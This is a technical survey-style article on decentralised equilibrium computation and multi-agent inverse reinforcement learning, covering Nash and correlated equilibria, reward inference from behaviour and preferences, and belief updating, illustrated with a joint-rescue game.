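# Decentralised equilibrium computation with learned reward models, from two-player collaboration to n-player general-sum games

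## Games, equilibria and what decentralised means

Decentralised equilibrium computation with learned reward models is a family of methods for players who act together without knowing one another's goals. A player may be a person, a robot or a program. Two drivers who reach a crossing at the same moment are in this position, since neither knows how aggressive the other is, and so are two rescuers who have never worked together. Each player observes the others' behaviour, estimates their goals and works out its own strategy from those estimates. The methods are decentralised because no central solver collects everyone's goals and plans for them. They draw on game theory for the idea of an equilibrium, and on reinforcement learning, the study of how a program can learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

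### Markov games and how rewards relate

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov game, in which several players move through a sequence of states and all of them influence where it leads. Mu, Chen and Jia (2026), in *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games*, use a version with a fixed number of steps. In slightly simplified form, its parts are:

- $n$ players, numbered $1$ to $n$;
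- a set of states $S$;
- for each player $i$, a set of actions $A_i$, from which all players choose at the same moment, so that together they produce a joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$;
- a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that joint action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- for each player $i$, a reward function $r_i(s, a)$;
- a horizon $T$, the number of steps in one play of the game.

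Both the next state and every player's reward depend on what all the players do. A policy $\pi_i$ gives player $i$ a probability for each action in each state, and $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$ lists everyone's policies. The value of $\pi$ to player $i$ is the total reward that the player can expect from it:

$$V_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_i(s^t, a^t)\right].$$

If $T = 1$, the Markov game reduces to a matrix game, as *A Black-box Approach for Non-stationary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out. The players choose once, and a payoff table determines what each of them gets.

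Games differ in how the players' reward functions relate to one another. In a common-reward game, all players have the same reward function, $r_1 = \dots = r_n$. In a zero-sum game, the rewards always add up to zero, so with two players one can gain only what the other loses. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models* (Li, Lanctot and colleagues, 2023) defines a general-sum game as one with no restriction on the rewards. By this definition, common-reward and zero-sum games are special cases of general-sum games, but in practice people use "general-sum" for games where each player has its own reward function and no fixed relation holds between these functions.

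Collaborative games can belong to more than one of these classes, because a game is collaborative if the players gain by coordinating, whether or not their rewards are identical. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) uses a collaborative search-and-rescue task in its experiments. A Medic and an Explorer can evacuate a victim only if both stand at the same place and choose to evacuate at the same time. They can still disagree about what to do next because their rewards differ. The Medic's reward function puts a weight of 0.63 on evacuating and 0.06 on searching new locations, while the Explorer's weights are 0.50 and 0.25.

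The literature's vocabulary is a trap here. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reserves "cooperative" for games with one shared reward, and many others do the same. In such a game a player that knows its own reward already knows everybody's, so it has nothing to infer about what its teammates want. The problem of learning reward models only begins once the rewards can differ. (Cooperative game theory, which studies how coalitions form and divide their gains, is a different subject again.)

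The running example is the joint-rescue game, a small matrix game in which each of $n \geq 2$ players chooses to help with a rescue or search alone. A player who helps receives 1.5 if all players help and 0 otherwise. A player who searches alone always receives 1.

| | All the others help | At least one other player searches |
|---|---|---|
| You help | 1.5 | 0 |
| You search | 1 | 1 |

The game is collaborative because everyone does best when everyone helps. But it is not a common-reward game, since you get 0 and I get 1 if you help and I search.

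### Best response and Nash equilibrium

Write $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except player $i$. A best response is a policy that earns player $i$ as much as possible, given what the others do:

$$\pi_i^{*} \in \arg\max_{\pi_i'} V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}).$$

Once the other players' policies are fixed, a player can treat them as part of the environment, and finding a best response becomes an ordinary single-player problem. This makes decentralised methods possible, because a player with a good enough model of the others can work on its own problem with standard tools. In the joint-rescue game, let $p$ be the probability that all the others help. Helping is worth $1.5p$ and searching is worth 1, so helping is the best response when $p$ is above two thirds, and searching when it is below.

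A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each player's policy is a best response to the rest:

$$V_i(\pi) \geq V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi_i'.$$

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone, and any players who randomise do so independently. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, recall the standard result that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium, though finding one may be computationally intractable.

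Whatever the number of players, the joint-rescue game has two Nash equilibria in which nobody randomises, one where everyone helps and one where everyone searches. If everyone helps, switching to searching lowers a player's payoff from 1.5 to 1. If everyone searches, switching to helping lowers it from 1 to 0. Any other combination has at least one helper and at least one searcher, and is not an equilibrium because a helper gets 0 and would get 1 by searching.

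This is an extreme case of a family of games that van Damme and Carlsson (1993) analyse in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*. Each of $n$ identical players picks a safe action with a fixed payoff or a risky one that pays more as more players choose it. The name "stag hunt" comes from Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag together or chase hares alone. Van Damme and Carlsson prove that, unless payoffs tie exactly, there are exactly two equilibria without randomisation, everyone safe and everyone risky. Both are strict, meaning that a player who deviates alone is worse off. Dividing the joint-rescue payoffs by 1.5 gives the version of their game in which the safe payoff is 2/3 and the risky action pays only when everyone takes it. Randomising adds more equilibria. For instance, in the two-player rescue game, each player can help with probability two thirds, which leaves the other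 indifferent and gives both an expected payoff of only 1.

All-help and all-search are both Nash equilibria, so the Nash condition does not pick out a single outcome. All-help gives each player 1.5, while all-search gives each player 1. Mao and Başar (2021) note in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* that this difficulty does not arise in two-player zero-sum games, because all Nash equilibria of such a game have the same value. In general-sum games the values can differ, so it matters which equilibrium the players reach. Getting them to settle on the same one is the problem of equilibrium selection.

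Real algorithms rarely hit an equilibrium exactly, so we need a measure of how far off they are. The most that player $i$ could gain by deviating alone from $\pi$ is

$$g_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi_i'} V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi).$$

An $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium is a set of policies for which $g_i(\pi) \leq \varepsilon$ for every player. The Nash gap combines these gains into one number, which some papers define as the largest gain, $\max_i g_i(\pi)$, and others as the sum, $\sum_i g_i(\pi)$. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) defines an approximate equilibrium as a set of policies whose Nash gap is at most $\varepsilon$.

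Whether the gap is defined as the largest gain or the sum of gains matters when there are many players. Suppose the joint-rescue game has five players, three helping and two searching. Each helper could gain 1 by searching instead, and neither searcher could gain by switching, so the largest gain is 1 and the sum is 3. In general the sum can be up to $n$ times the largest gain, so it can grow as players join even if no individual has more reason to deviate. Under either definition, a gap of zero does not guarantee a good outcome, since all-search also has a gap of zero.

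### Correlated and noisy play

Two other solution concepts come up often in this literature. One allows players to correlate their random choices, and the other allows them to sometimes choose actions that are not best for them.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution $\sigma$ over joint actions. Imagine that a shared signal draws a joint action from $\sigma$ and each player carries out its own part. Before the draw, any player may opt out and commit to one fixed action instead. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if nobody gains by opting out:

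$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}[r_i(a)] \geq \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}[r_i(a_i', a_{-i})] \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every action } a_i'.$$

That is the condition for a matrix game. In a Markov game, values replace one-off rewards and the player who opts out commits to a policy of its own. The approximate version, as before, allows a gain of up to $\varepsilon$. Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the reverse fails. (The plain "correlated equilibrium" lies in between: it lets players see their own part of the draw before deciding whether to follow it, which is a harder test to pass.)

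Mao and Başar illustrate the difference with the game of Hawk-Dove. If both players yield, each gets 4. If one yields and the other fights, the fighter gets 5 and the one who yields gets 1. If both fight, each gets 0. Suppose a signal chooses with equal probability between "both yield", "only the first fights" and "only the second fights". Each player then expects $(4 + 5 + 1)/3$, or about 3.33. A player who ignores the signal expects 3 by always yielding and 3.33 by always fighting, so neither player gains by opting out. Independent randomisation could not produce this pattern, because players who each fought a third of the time would sometimes fight at once.

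If everyone in the joint-rescue game helps when a shared coin lands heads and searches when it lands tails, each player's expected payoff is 1.25. A player who always searched would expect 1, and one who always helped would expect 0.75, so the arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium. If two players each toss their own coin instead, the expected payoff falls to 0.875, and either player would do better by always searching.

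Quantal response deals with imperfect players. Mazumdar and colleagues define it as a continuous rule under which better actions get higher probability, without the best one ever getting all of it. The most common form is the logit rule. If $q(a)$ is the reward that a player expects from action $a$, then

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{\exp(q(a)/\lambda)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(q(a')/\lambda)},$$

where $\lambda > 0$ sets the amount of noise. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero the rule approaches a best response, and as it grows the choice approaches a uniform lottery. A player in the joint-rescue game who is sure that everybody else will help chooses to help 99.3% of the time at $\lambda = 0.1$, and 73% of the time at $\lambda = 0.5$. If all players respond to one another in this noisy way, and their policies are consistent with one another, they are in a quantal response equilibrium.

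Noise of this sort is also useful in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. An observer who assumed that players never make mistakes would have to reject the correct reward function after a single mistake.

### Three senses of "decentralised"

"Decentralised" can mean that each player learns its own models of the others, that each computes its own strategy, or that each acts without exchanging messages. A method may have one of these properties without the others.

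According to Amato, the most common arrangement in multi-agent reinforcement learning is centralised training for decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm that computes the policies may use any information available, including the other players' policies. Afterwards, each player acts only on its own observations. This arrangement doesn't help players who first meet during execution, because they never had a joint training phase.

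Mao and Başar use "decentralised" much more strictly. Each player sees the state, its own actions and its own rewards. It cannot communicate, no controller coordinates it, and it does not even know that other players exist. This is about as decentralised as a computation can be, but it involves no reward models. Mu and colleagues relax the conditions a little by letting players know their own reward functions and observe an aggregate, such as total electricity demand, but never an individual opponent's action, reward or policy. Both methods aim at coarse correlated equilibria, which reintroduces a little coordination at the end. To play the equilibrium that Mao and Başar's algorithm finds, the players replay their past strategies using a common random seed.

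*Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games* (Soltanian and Zhang, 2026) is closer to this report's subject. Each of the two players knows the parameter that describes its own goal, estimates the other's, and solves its own copy of the game. The players don't exchange estimates, but each knows the other's learning rule. If they also start from the same initial estimates, their estimates stay identical throughout the interaction. Soltanian and Zhang describe the learning as "effectively centralized", even though each player does it alone.

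For Wu and colleagues, the thing to get away from is a central learner that knows every player's reward function and computes a joint equilibrium from them. They object that this presupposes teammates with perfect knowledge of one another's preferences. In their method, each player instead holds beliefs about which of several candidate reward functions a teammate has, and plays a best response to the teammate it believes in. They call the result a "decentralized equilibrium". (Their test environment still has a signal in it: the Medic can call the Explorer over.)

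A decentralised equilibrium in this sense need not be a Nash equilibrium. Suppose Ann and Bob are playing the joint-rescue game. Ann believes that Bob is keen to help, so she helps. Bob believes that Ann prefers to search, so he searches. Both have responded optimally to the teammate they had in mind, but Ann gets 0 when she could have had 1. The two kinds of equilibrium coincide only if each player's model predicts the other players' actual behaviour well enough.

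Wu and colleagues tested their method on two collaborating players. They state that it can also be applied to $n$-player, general-sum problems, but give no experiment or proof for this. That leaves open what players can compute when each knows its own reward and must infer the others'. In the joint-rescue game, a player whose reward for searching is 2 will never help. A player with the standard payoffs won't help either if it expects the others to search. An observer would see the same behaviour from both, although the second player would help if it expected the others to.

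## Learning each player's reward from joint behaviour

To infer another player's reward from its behaviour, an observer must assume how rewards lead to behaviour. It can then look for rewards that would have made the observed actions likely. Maximum-entropy IRL is a standard way to do this for a single player, and most methods for several players build on it.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

More than one reward function can explain the same behaviour. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour optimal. To choose among the possible reward functions, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed that the model should match what the player did on average and otherwise predict behaviour that is as random as possible.

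To apply this, describe each trajectory $\xi$ (a sequence of states and actions) by a vector of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of victims evacuated and the number of new places searched. The player's total reward is a weighted sum of the features, $w \cdot \phi(\xi)$, and the observer has to find the weights $w$. The principle then gives each trajectory the probability

$$P(\xi \mid w) = \frac{\exp(w \cdot \phi(\xi))}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\xi'} \exp(w \cdot \phi(\xi')),$$

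where the sum runs over all possible trajectories. This is the logit rule with the noise $\lambda$ set to 1, applied to whole trajectories instead of single actions.

The observer picks the weights that make the $M$ observed trajectories most probable. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the log-likelihood as

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \left[ w \cdot \phi(\xi_m) - \log Z(w) \right].$$

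The derivative of $\log Z(w)$ is the feature count that the model expects, so the gradient per trajectory is the observed count minus the expected one:

$$\frac{1}{M}\nabla \mathcal{L}(w) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \phi(\xi_m) - \mathbb{E}_{w}[\phi(\xi)].$$

A feature's weight increases when the feature appears more often in the data than the model predicts, and decreases when it appears less often. (In programs that minimise the loss $-\mathcal{L}$, the gradient has the opposite sign, expected minus observed.) The log-likelihood is concave, as *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes, so any local maximum is also a global maximum.

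Suppose Ann always helps in the two-player joint-rescue game and sees Bob help in 8 rounds out of 10. She knows that searching pays him 1, and wants to estimate $w$, the value he puts on a successful rescue. At $w = 1$, the model predicts that he helps half the time. The gradient is $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$, so she raises $w$ until the predicted rate reaches 80%, at about $w = 2.39$. Bob's actual value could be different, because the formula fixes the noise $\lambda$ at 1. If he were less erratic, with $\lambda \approx 0.36$, he would help just as often at $w = 1.5$.

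If the next state is partly random, weighting trajectories by their total reward treats good luck as something the player chose. In maximum causal entropy IRL, each action can depend only on what has happened so far. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes it as a follow-up that addresses one of the older method's main theoretical drawbacks. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that maximising the likelihood and maximising the causal entropy are equivalent problems when rewards are linear in the features.

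### Solving the game or fixing the other players

With several players, the expected feature counts depend on everyone's policies. One way to compute them is to run an equilibrium solver inside the learning loop. The algorithm computes the equilibrium for a guessed set of reward functions, compares it with the observed play, adjusts the guess and repeats. This takes a lot of computation because each step requires solving a whole game.

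Multiple equilibria are a worse problem. Suppose two rescuers with the standard payoffs always search, and the learner correctly guesses that a successful rescue is worth 1.5 to them. If its solver returns the all-help equilibrium, the learner will reject the correct rewards. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, point out that the likelihood is unclear when the equilibrium isn't unique. They develop separate methods for five solution concepts in two-player games, including the Nash equilibrium with the highest total value. The observer has to know in advance which concept the players follow, because their actions don't reveal it.

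Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, avoid the solver by testing the observed strategies directly. Let $x$ be those strategies, $\theta$ the unknown parameters of the rewards and $u_i$ player $i$'s expected payoff. Their method solves

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{y} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ u_i(y_i, x_{-i}; \theta) - u_i(x; \theta) \right].$$

The inner part finds each player's most profitable deviation $y_i$, so its value is the Nash gap of the observed play, defined here as the sum of the players' gains. The outer part searches for rewards that bring this gap to zero. If each player's gain is convex in $\theta$, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Goktas and colleagues applied an extension of the method to Spanish electricity prices, where it forecast better than ARIMA, a common statistical model.

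The observed strategies $x$ stay fixed throughout this calculation. If every player has its own parameters, the sum therefore splits into $n$ separate problems, one per player. That suggests a decentralised approach, in which the observer fixes the other players at their observed behaviour and learns one reward at a time. (Theory-of-mind IRL, which Wu and colleagues use, instead predicts the teammate from beliefs about its goals.)

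### The single-agent reduction

Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out this approach for Markov games. Let $\pi^E$ be the policies that produced the demonstrations. If the others keep to these policies, player $i$ faces a single-player problem with transitions and rewards

$$P^{i}(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi^E_j(a_j \mid s), \qquad r^{i}(s, a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i} \sim \pi^E_{-i}}\left[r_i(s, a_i, a_{-i})\right].$$

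The algorithm has three steps:

1. Estimate every player's policy from the demonstrations, for example by training a network to predict its actions.
2. For each player $i$, build the single-player problem above from the other players' estimated policies.
3. Run a single-agent IRL method on each problem, and return the $n$ learned rewards $\hat r_1, \dots, \hat r_n$.

The IRL method must have a property that Fu and colleagues call utility matching. If we learn a reward from a policy and then find an optimal policy for the learned reward, the new policy must earn within $\varepsilon$ of the original under every reward function in the class we are considering. This rules out the all-zero reward, for which every policy is optimal. Methods that match feature counts have this property for linear rewards with bounded weights, because equal feature counts give equal rewards.

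Their Theorem 4.1 states that the observed play $\pi^E$ is an $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium under the learned rewards. The proof is short. Fix the other players at $\pi^E_{-i}$, and let $\hat\pi_i$ be an optimal policy for player $i$ under $\hat r_i$. Write $\hat V_i$ for the value under this reward. Utility matching holds for every reward in the class, including $\hat r_i$ itself, so

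$$\hat V_i(\hat\pi_i, \pi^E_{-i}) - \hat V_i(\pi^E_i, \pi^E_{-i}) \leq \varepsilon.$$

The first term is the most that player $i$ could earn against these opponents, so the left-hand side is the most it could gain by deviating alone. The same argument applies to every player.

This theorem is about the old policies under the new rewards. A player that wants to use the learned rewards also needs to know whether the relearned policies $\hat\pi$ are close to an equilibrium of the true game. For matrix games, Theorem 4.2 shows that if the demonstrations were a $\delta$-approximate equilibrium under the true rewards, then $\hat\pi$ is a $(2n\varepsilon + \delta)$-approximate one. With ten players and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, relearning adds at most 0.2 to the largest gain a player can get by deviating.

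The proof replaces the demonstrated policies with the relearned ones one player at a time, and each replacement adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the error. In a matrix game, changing the other players' policies only changes the reward for each of a player's actions. Fu and colleagues assume a reward class broad enough to include these altered rewards, so utility matching still applies. In a Markov game, the others' policies also affect which states a player reaches. Suppose Bob always held a door open in the demonstrations, but the relearned Bob sometimes lets it close. Ann now faces a different single-player problem from the one in which her policy's utility matched. The proof therefore requires that players can't affect one another's dynamics, which Fu and colleagues concede "is rarely true in a Markov game".

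Errors in the first step also matter more in long games. If each estimated policy is off by at most $c$ in total variation, the guarantee loosens by $2 r_{\max} n c / (1-\gamma)^2$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $c = 0.01$, the total discounted reward is at most 10, but the extra term is 4 for two players and 10 for five, which makes the five-player bound uninformative.

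The reduction performed better in practice than the theory guarantees. Fu and colleagues tried it on Keep-Away, a Markov game in which one player heads for a target and an adversary pushes it away. The Nash gap, the largest gain from deviating, was 0.067 with the reduction, 0.011 for the demonstrations and 41.3 for random play. It was 0.033 for an imitation method with an equilibrium solver and 0.032 for plain copying. Fu and colleagues regard the three methods as roughly equivalent. But the first player's average return was −6.50 with the reduction and −3.84 in the demonstrations, so the outcomes differed despite the small Nash gap.

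### From adversarial training to inverse Q-learning

*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) introduced the best-known early method for large multi-player games. It instead uses the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium, which is meant to allow for mistakes and give a single prediction for each set of rewards. If the players revise their actions in turn, each using the logit rule to respond to the others' current actions, their joint actions follow a fixed distribution in the long run. This distribution is the equilibrium.

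The joint distribution has no convenient formula, but the distribution of each player's action given everyone else's does. Yu and colleagues therefore maximise the product of these conditional probabilities, known as a pseudolikelihood. They prove that, with enough demonstrations, this recovers the same rewards as maximising the full likelihood, provided the demonstrations come from such an equilibrium.

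To avoid summing over all trajectories, the method trains two networks per player against each other. A discriminator learns to distinguish demonstrated behaviour from generated behaviour, while a policy learns to generate behaviour that the discriminator misclassifies as demonstrated. The reward estimate is part of the discriminator. On a task where three players must cover three landmarks, the learned policies scored −47.5, compared with −43.2 for the experts and −52.8 for a multi-agent imitation method. On a competitive task, the average correlation between learned and true rewards was 0.69, compared with 0.45 for the imitation method.

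The equilibrium assumption can be badly wrong, though. In the two-player rescue game with $\lambda = 0.1$, players who take turns revising their actions search together 99.3% of the time. A well-coordinated pair that always helps would contradict the model, even though all-help is a Nash equilibrium.

Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, dispense with the adversarial training. A Q-function gives the total future reward that a player can expect after an action, and in a game it depends on everyone's actions. They average out the others:

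$$\bar Q_i(s, a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i} \sim \pi_{-i}}\left[Q_i(s, a_i, a_{-i})\right].$$

The player's policy is then the logit rule applied to $\bar Q_i$. With the other players fixed, this is again a single-player problem, and the existing method IQ-Learn fits the Q-function directly to the demonstrations. Subtracting the expected value of the next state from $\bar Q_i$ gives the average immediate reward for each of the player's own actions. The last step fits a full reward function to those averages.

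Haynam and colleagues tested the method, MAMQL, with simulated experts in three environments. Gems is a grid world where two players collect gems alone or together, Overcooked has two cooks making soup, and Highway-Env has four cars crossing an intersection. Average returns were as follows:

| | Gems (per player) | Overcooked | Highway-Env |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
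| IQ-Learn with all players' actions as input | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| Yu and colleagues' adversarial method | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MAMQL also needed far less training, between 4,000 and 13,000 episodes compared with 100,000 for the adversarial method. In Overcooked, it reached only about half the expert return. The adversarial method did far worse in these experiments than on Yu and colleagues' own tasks, so the choice of tasks and settings may explain some of the difference between the two methods. Haynam and colleagues report that MAMQL's reward errors were 3 to 300 times smaller than those of the baselines. However, many reward functions have the same averages over the other players' actions, and the demonstrations alone aren't enough to tell them apart.

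### What behaviour leaves undetermined

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the whole set of rewards that could explain an observed equilibrium instead of picking one. They call this the feasible reward set. If the players of a matrix game always choose the joint action $a^*$, it is

$$\mathcal{R}(a^*) = \left\{ r : r_i(a^*_i, a^*_{-i}) \geq r_i(a_i', a^*_{-i}) \text{ for every player } i \text{ and every action } a_i' \right\}.$$

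For Markov games, the equilibrium conditions use values instead of one-off rewards. The conditions compare $a^*$ only with joint actions in which one player deviates, so any reward is feasible when two or more players deviate at once. If each of $n$ players has $m$ actions, a player's reward table has $m^n$ entries, but only $m$ of them appear in that player's conditions. In a five-player rescue with two actions each, that is 2 of 32 entries.

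Suppose everybody searches in the joint-rescue game. This is an equilibrium as long as searching, which gives a reward of 1, is at least as good as helping alone, which gives 0. That condition doesn't involve the value of a successful rescue, which could be 1.5, a million or minus ten. If Ann learns Bob's reward from this behaviour, she can't tell whether he would welcome a joint rescue.

Observing the better equilibrium isn't enough to identify the players' rewards either. Freihaut and Ramponi consider a stag hunt in which both hunters go for the stag, and give two other games that explain this behaviour equally well. In one, hunting the stag is best whatever the other hunter does, so both hunting hare is no longer an equilibrium. The other has new equilibria in which the hunters choose different animals.

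Rewards are also ambiguous with a single player, but all policies that are optimal for a given reward earn the same under it. In a game, the ambiguity can change which equilibria exist. Fu and colleagues show this with Chicken, where two drivers approach an intersection and each wants to go straight if the other swerves. They ran their reduction on play in which one driver always swerved and the other always went straight. The learned rewards reproduced this behaviour exactly, but they were higher for the first driver when swerving and for the second when going straight, whatever the other did. If the first driver met someone who always swerves, the model would predict that both swerve, but the real driver would go straight.

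Fu and colleagues tested learned rewards in a simulated first-price auction with four bidders. They learned the first bidder's reward, lowered the other three bidders' average valuations by 1, and had the first bidder play the new auction with its learned reward. With its true reward, the bidder earned 0.464. With a neural-network reward, it earned 0.366, less than the 0.386 from repeating the old strategy, although the same reward had given it 87% of the ideal payoff against the original rivals.

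### Other partners, simpler rewards and noise

Fu and colleagues ask for rewards that predict how well a player can do against any co-players, and call this property player-agnostic rationality. It is natural to learn such rewards from data in which the same player meets different partners. If Bob searches when his partner always searches, but helps when his partner always helps, a successful rescue must be worth at least 1 to him.

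Freihaut and Ramponi consider a stricter definition of the feasible set, under which the learned rewards must explain every equilibrium of the original game. This definition would exclude the two false stag hunts, but it is hard to use because the observer would need to know all the equilibria, and even one can be intractable to compute.

Assumptions about the form of the reward can help instead. In the auction, a bidder's payoff depends on a single unknown, its average valuation of the item. When Fu and colleagues learned just this number, the bidder earned 0.458 against the new rivals, close to the ideal 0.464. This works well for auctions because the rules determine how valuations and bids turn into payoffs, but two strangers on a rescue mission have no such rules.

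Noise also helps, perhaps surprisingly. In entropy-regularised play, each player gets a bonus for randomness, which leads to quantal response. Every action then has some probability, and the probabilities carry information about rewards. Suppose two rescuers each help with probability $p$. If a successful rescue is worth $w$, the logit rule gives

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{wp - 1}{\lambda}.$$

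If each player helps 19.6% of the time and the observer knows that $\lambda = 0.5$, the only solution is $w = 1.5$. The players mostly search, but their occasional attempts to help let the observer infer $w$, which wouldn't be possible under Nash play.

However, the observer has to know $\lambda$. Assuming 0.25 instead of 0.5 would give $w = 3.3$. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, analyse this problem for two-player zero-sum games. Multiplying all rewards and the noise by the same number doesn't change behaviour, so a careful player with little at stake looks like a careless one with a lot at stake. They get a unique answer by fixing the overall size of the reward parameters in advance, provided the play is varied enough. A wrong guess about the size still gives the right relative weights. In the rescue game, the observer could instead find $\lambda$ from more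 data. Next to a partner who always searches, Bob's log-odds of helping are $-1/\lambda$, so if he helps 11.9% of the time, $\lambda$ must be 0.5.

Freihaut and Ramponi see noise as a way to give a game a single equilibrium, but this works only if the noise is strong enough. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the two-player rescue game has one quantal response equilibrium where both players nearly always help and another where each helps about once in 22,000 rounds. Observing the second equilibrium would reveal practically nothing about $w$.

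Noisy play reveals only the reward for each of a player's own actions averaged over what the other players do. To recover the rewards up to a constant, Freihaut and Ramponi have to assume a two-player zero-sum game in which the reward is a sum of separate terms for each player's action. The amount of data needed is also an obstacle, because their bound on the number of samples is proportional to the number of joint actions. With two actions each, two players have 4 joint actions and ten players have 1,024. They also assume that the observer can try any joint action in any state.

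Even a precisely determined reward may not fully explain a player's behaviour. The player may search because it is pessimistic about the others, or help because it cares about them.

### Asking for preferences

Behaviour never shows what players think of outcomes they avoid, but we can ask them. In preference-based learning, a player, or a person judging on its behalf, compares two trajectories. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to general-sum games, with one reward model per player. They use the Bradley-Terry model, which is the logit rule for a choice between two trajectories $\tau$ and $\tau'$:

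$$\Pr(i \text{ prefers } \tau \text{ to } \tau') = \frac{\exp(r_i(\tau))}{\exp(r_i(\tau)) + \exp(r_i(\tau'))}.$$

Here $r_i(\tau)$ is player $i$'s total reward along the trajectory.

Whether the players can find an equilibrium depends on which trajectories they compare. Zhang and colleagues prove that data covering only a Nash equilibrium is not enough to find an approximate one, although data covering the optimal policy is enough when there is only one player. In the rescue game, players who compared only examples of all-help would never learn what a lone searcher gets, so they couldn't tell whether all-help is an equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues also prove that data covering the equilibrium and every deviation from it by a single player is enough, but the algorithm in that proof is too slow to use.

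Their experiments used a faster algorithm and simulated preferences. In Overcooked, training on expert play alone gave an average return of 3.4. Making a quarter of the data random play raised this to 35.3. The return was 221.8 when half the data was expert play, a quarter was random play and a quarter paired an expert with a less skilled partner. Diversity made little difference in the simplest environment, and in a chase game the share of expert play mattered more. These results support the advice about data, but because the faster algorithm maximises the sum of the players' learned rewards, they don't test whether the method finds equilibria when interests differ.

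*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (2026) later proves a bound on the error in the learned rewards. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The comparisons must cover every situation relevant to the player's role, and the result determines the reward only up to the choice of zero point and unit.

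Some methods combine reward learning with the choice of strategy. *O-MAPL* (2025) fits Q-functions directly to the comparisons, which avoids mismatches between separate reward-learning and policy-learning phases. *Learning generalized Nash equilibria from pairwise preferences* (Krupa and Bemporad, 2026) presents an algorithm that selects comparisons as it learns. Each player compares two decisions, the algorithm fits a game to the answers, and further comparisons are divided between unexplored decisions and those near the fitted game's equilibrium. Krupa and Bemporad tested the algorithm numerically on control problems and standard examples from the literature.

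Answers that are pure rankings, without the noise that the Bradley-Terry model relies on, reveal less. *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (2026) points out that best responses and Nash equilibria without randomisation depend only on which actions each player prefers when the others' actions are fixed. Many other quantities depend on the sizes of the rewards. Suppose Bob tells Ann that he ranks a successful rescue above searching, and searching above helping in vain. If her ranking is the same, she can conclude that all-help and all-search are both equilibria. But she can't tell from his ranking how sure he must be that she will help before he helps too. He must be at least 91% sure if a successful rescue is worth 1.1 to him, but only 1% sure if it is worth 100.

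## Computing a strategy against a modelled teammate

A player's actions depend on its reward and on what it expects from the others. Wu and colleagues' theory-of-mind method models both in two phases. In the first, each player keeps beliefs about which of several reward profiles its teammate has, and updates them as it watches the teammate act. In the second, an IRL algorithm searches for the reward that best explains each player's own behaviour, given those beliefs.

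An analyst studying recordings of a team needs both phases, because the analyst doesn't know anyone's reward. This is the use that Wu and colleagues tested. A player in the middle of a task already knows its own reward, so it can skip the IRL and needs only the beliefs and a planner that finds a best response to them.

### Updating beliefs and responding to them

Let $m$ be a reward profile on Ann's list and $b(m)$ the probability she gives to Bob having it. When Bob takes action $a$ after a history $h$, she applies Bayes' rule:

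$$b'(m) = \frac{\Pr(a \mid m, h)\, b(m)}{\sum_{m'} \Pr(a \mid m', h)\, b(m')}.$$

A profile gains probability if it made the action more likely than the other profiles did. Ann's starting beliefs can be uniform, or favour a profile if she has background information. Bob may use a different list and different starting beliefs when he models her.

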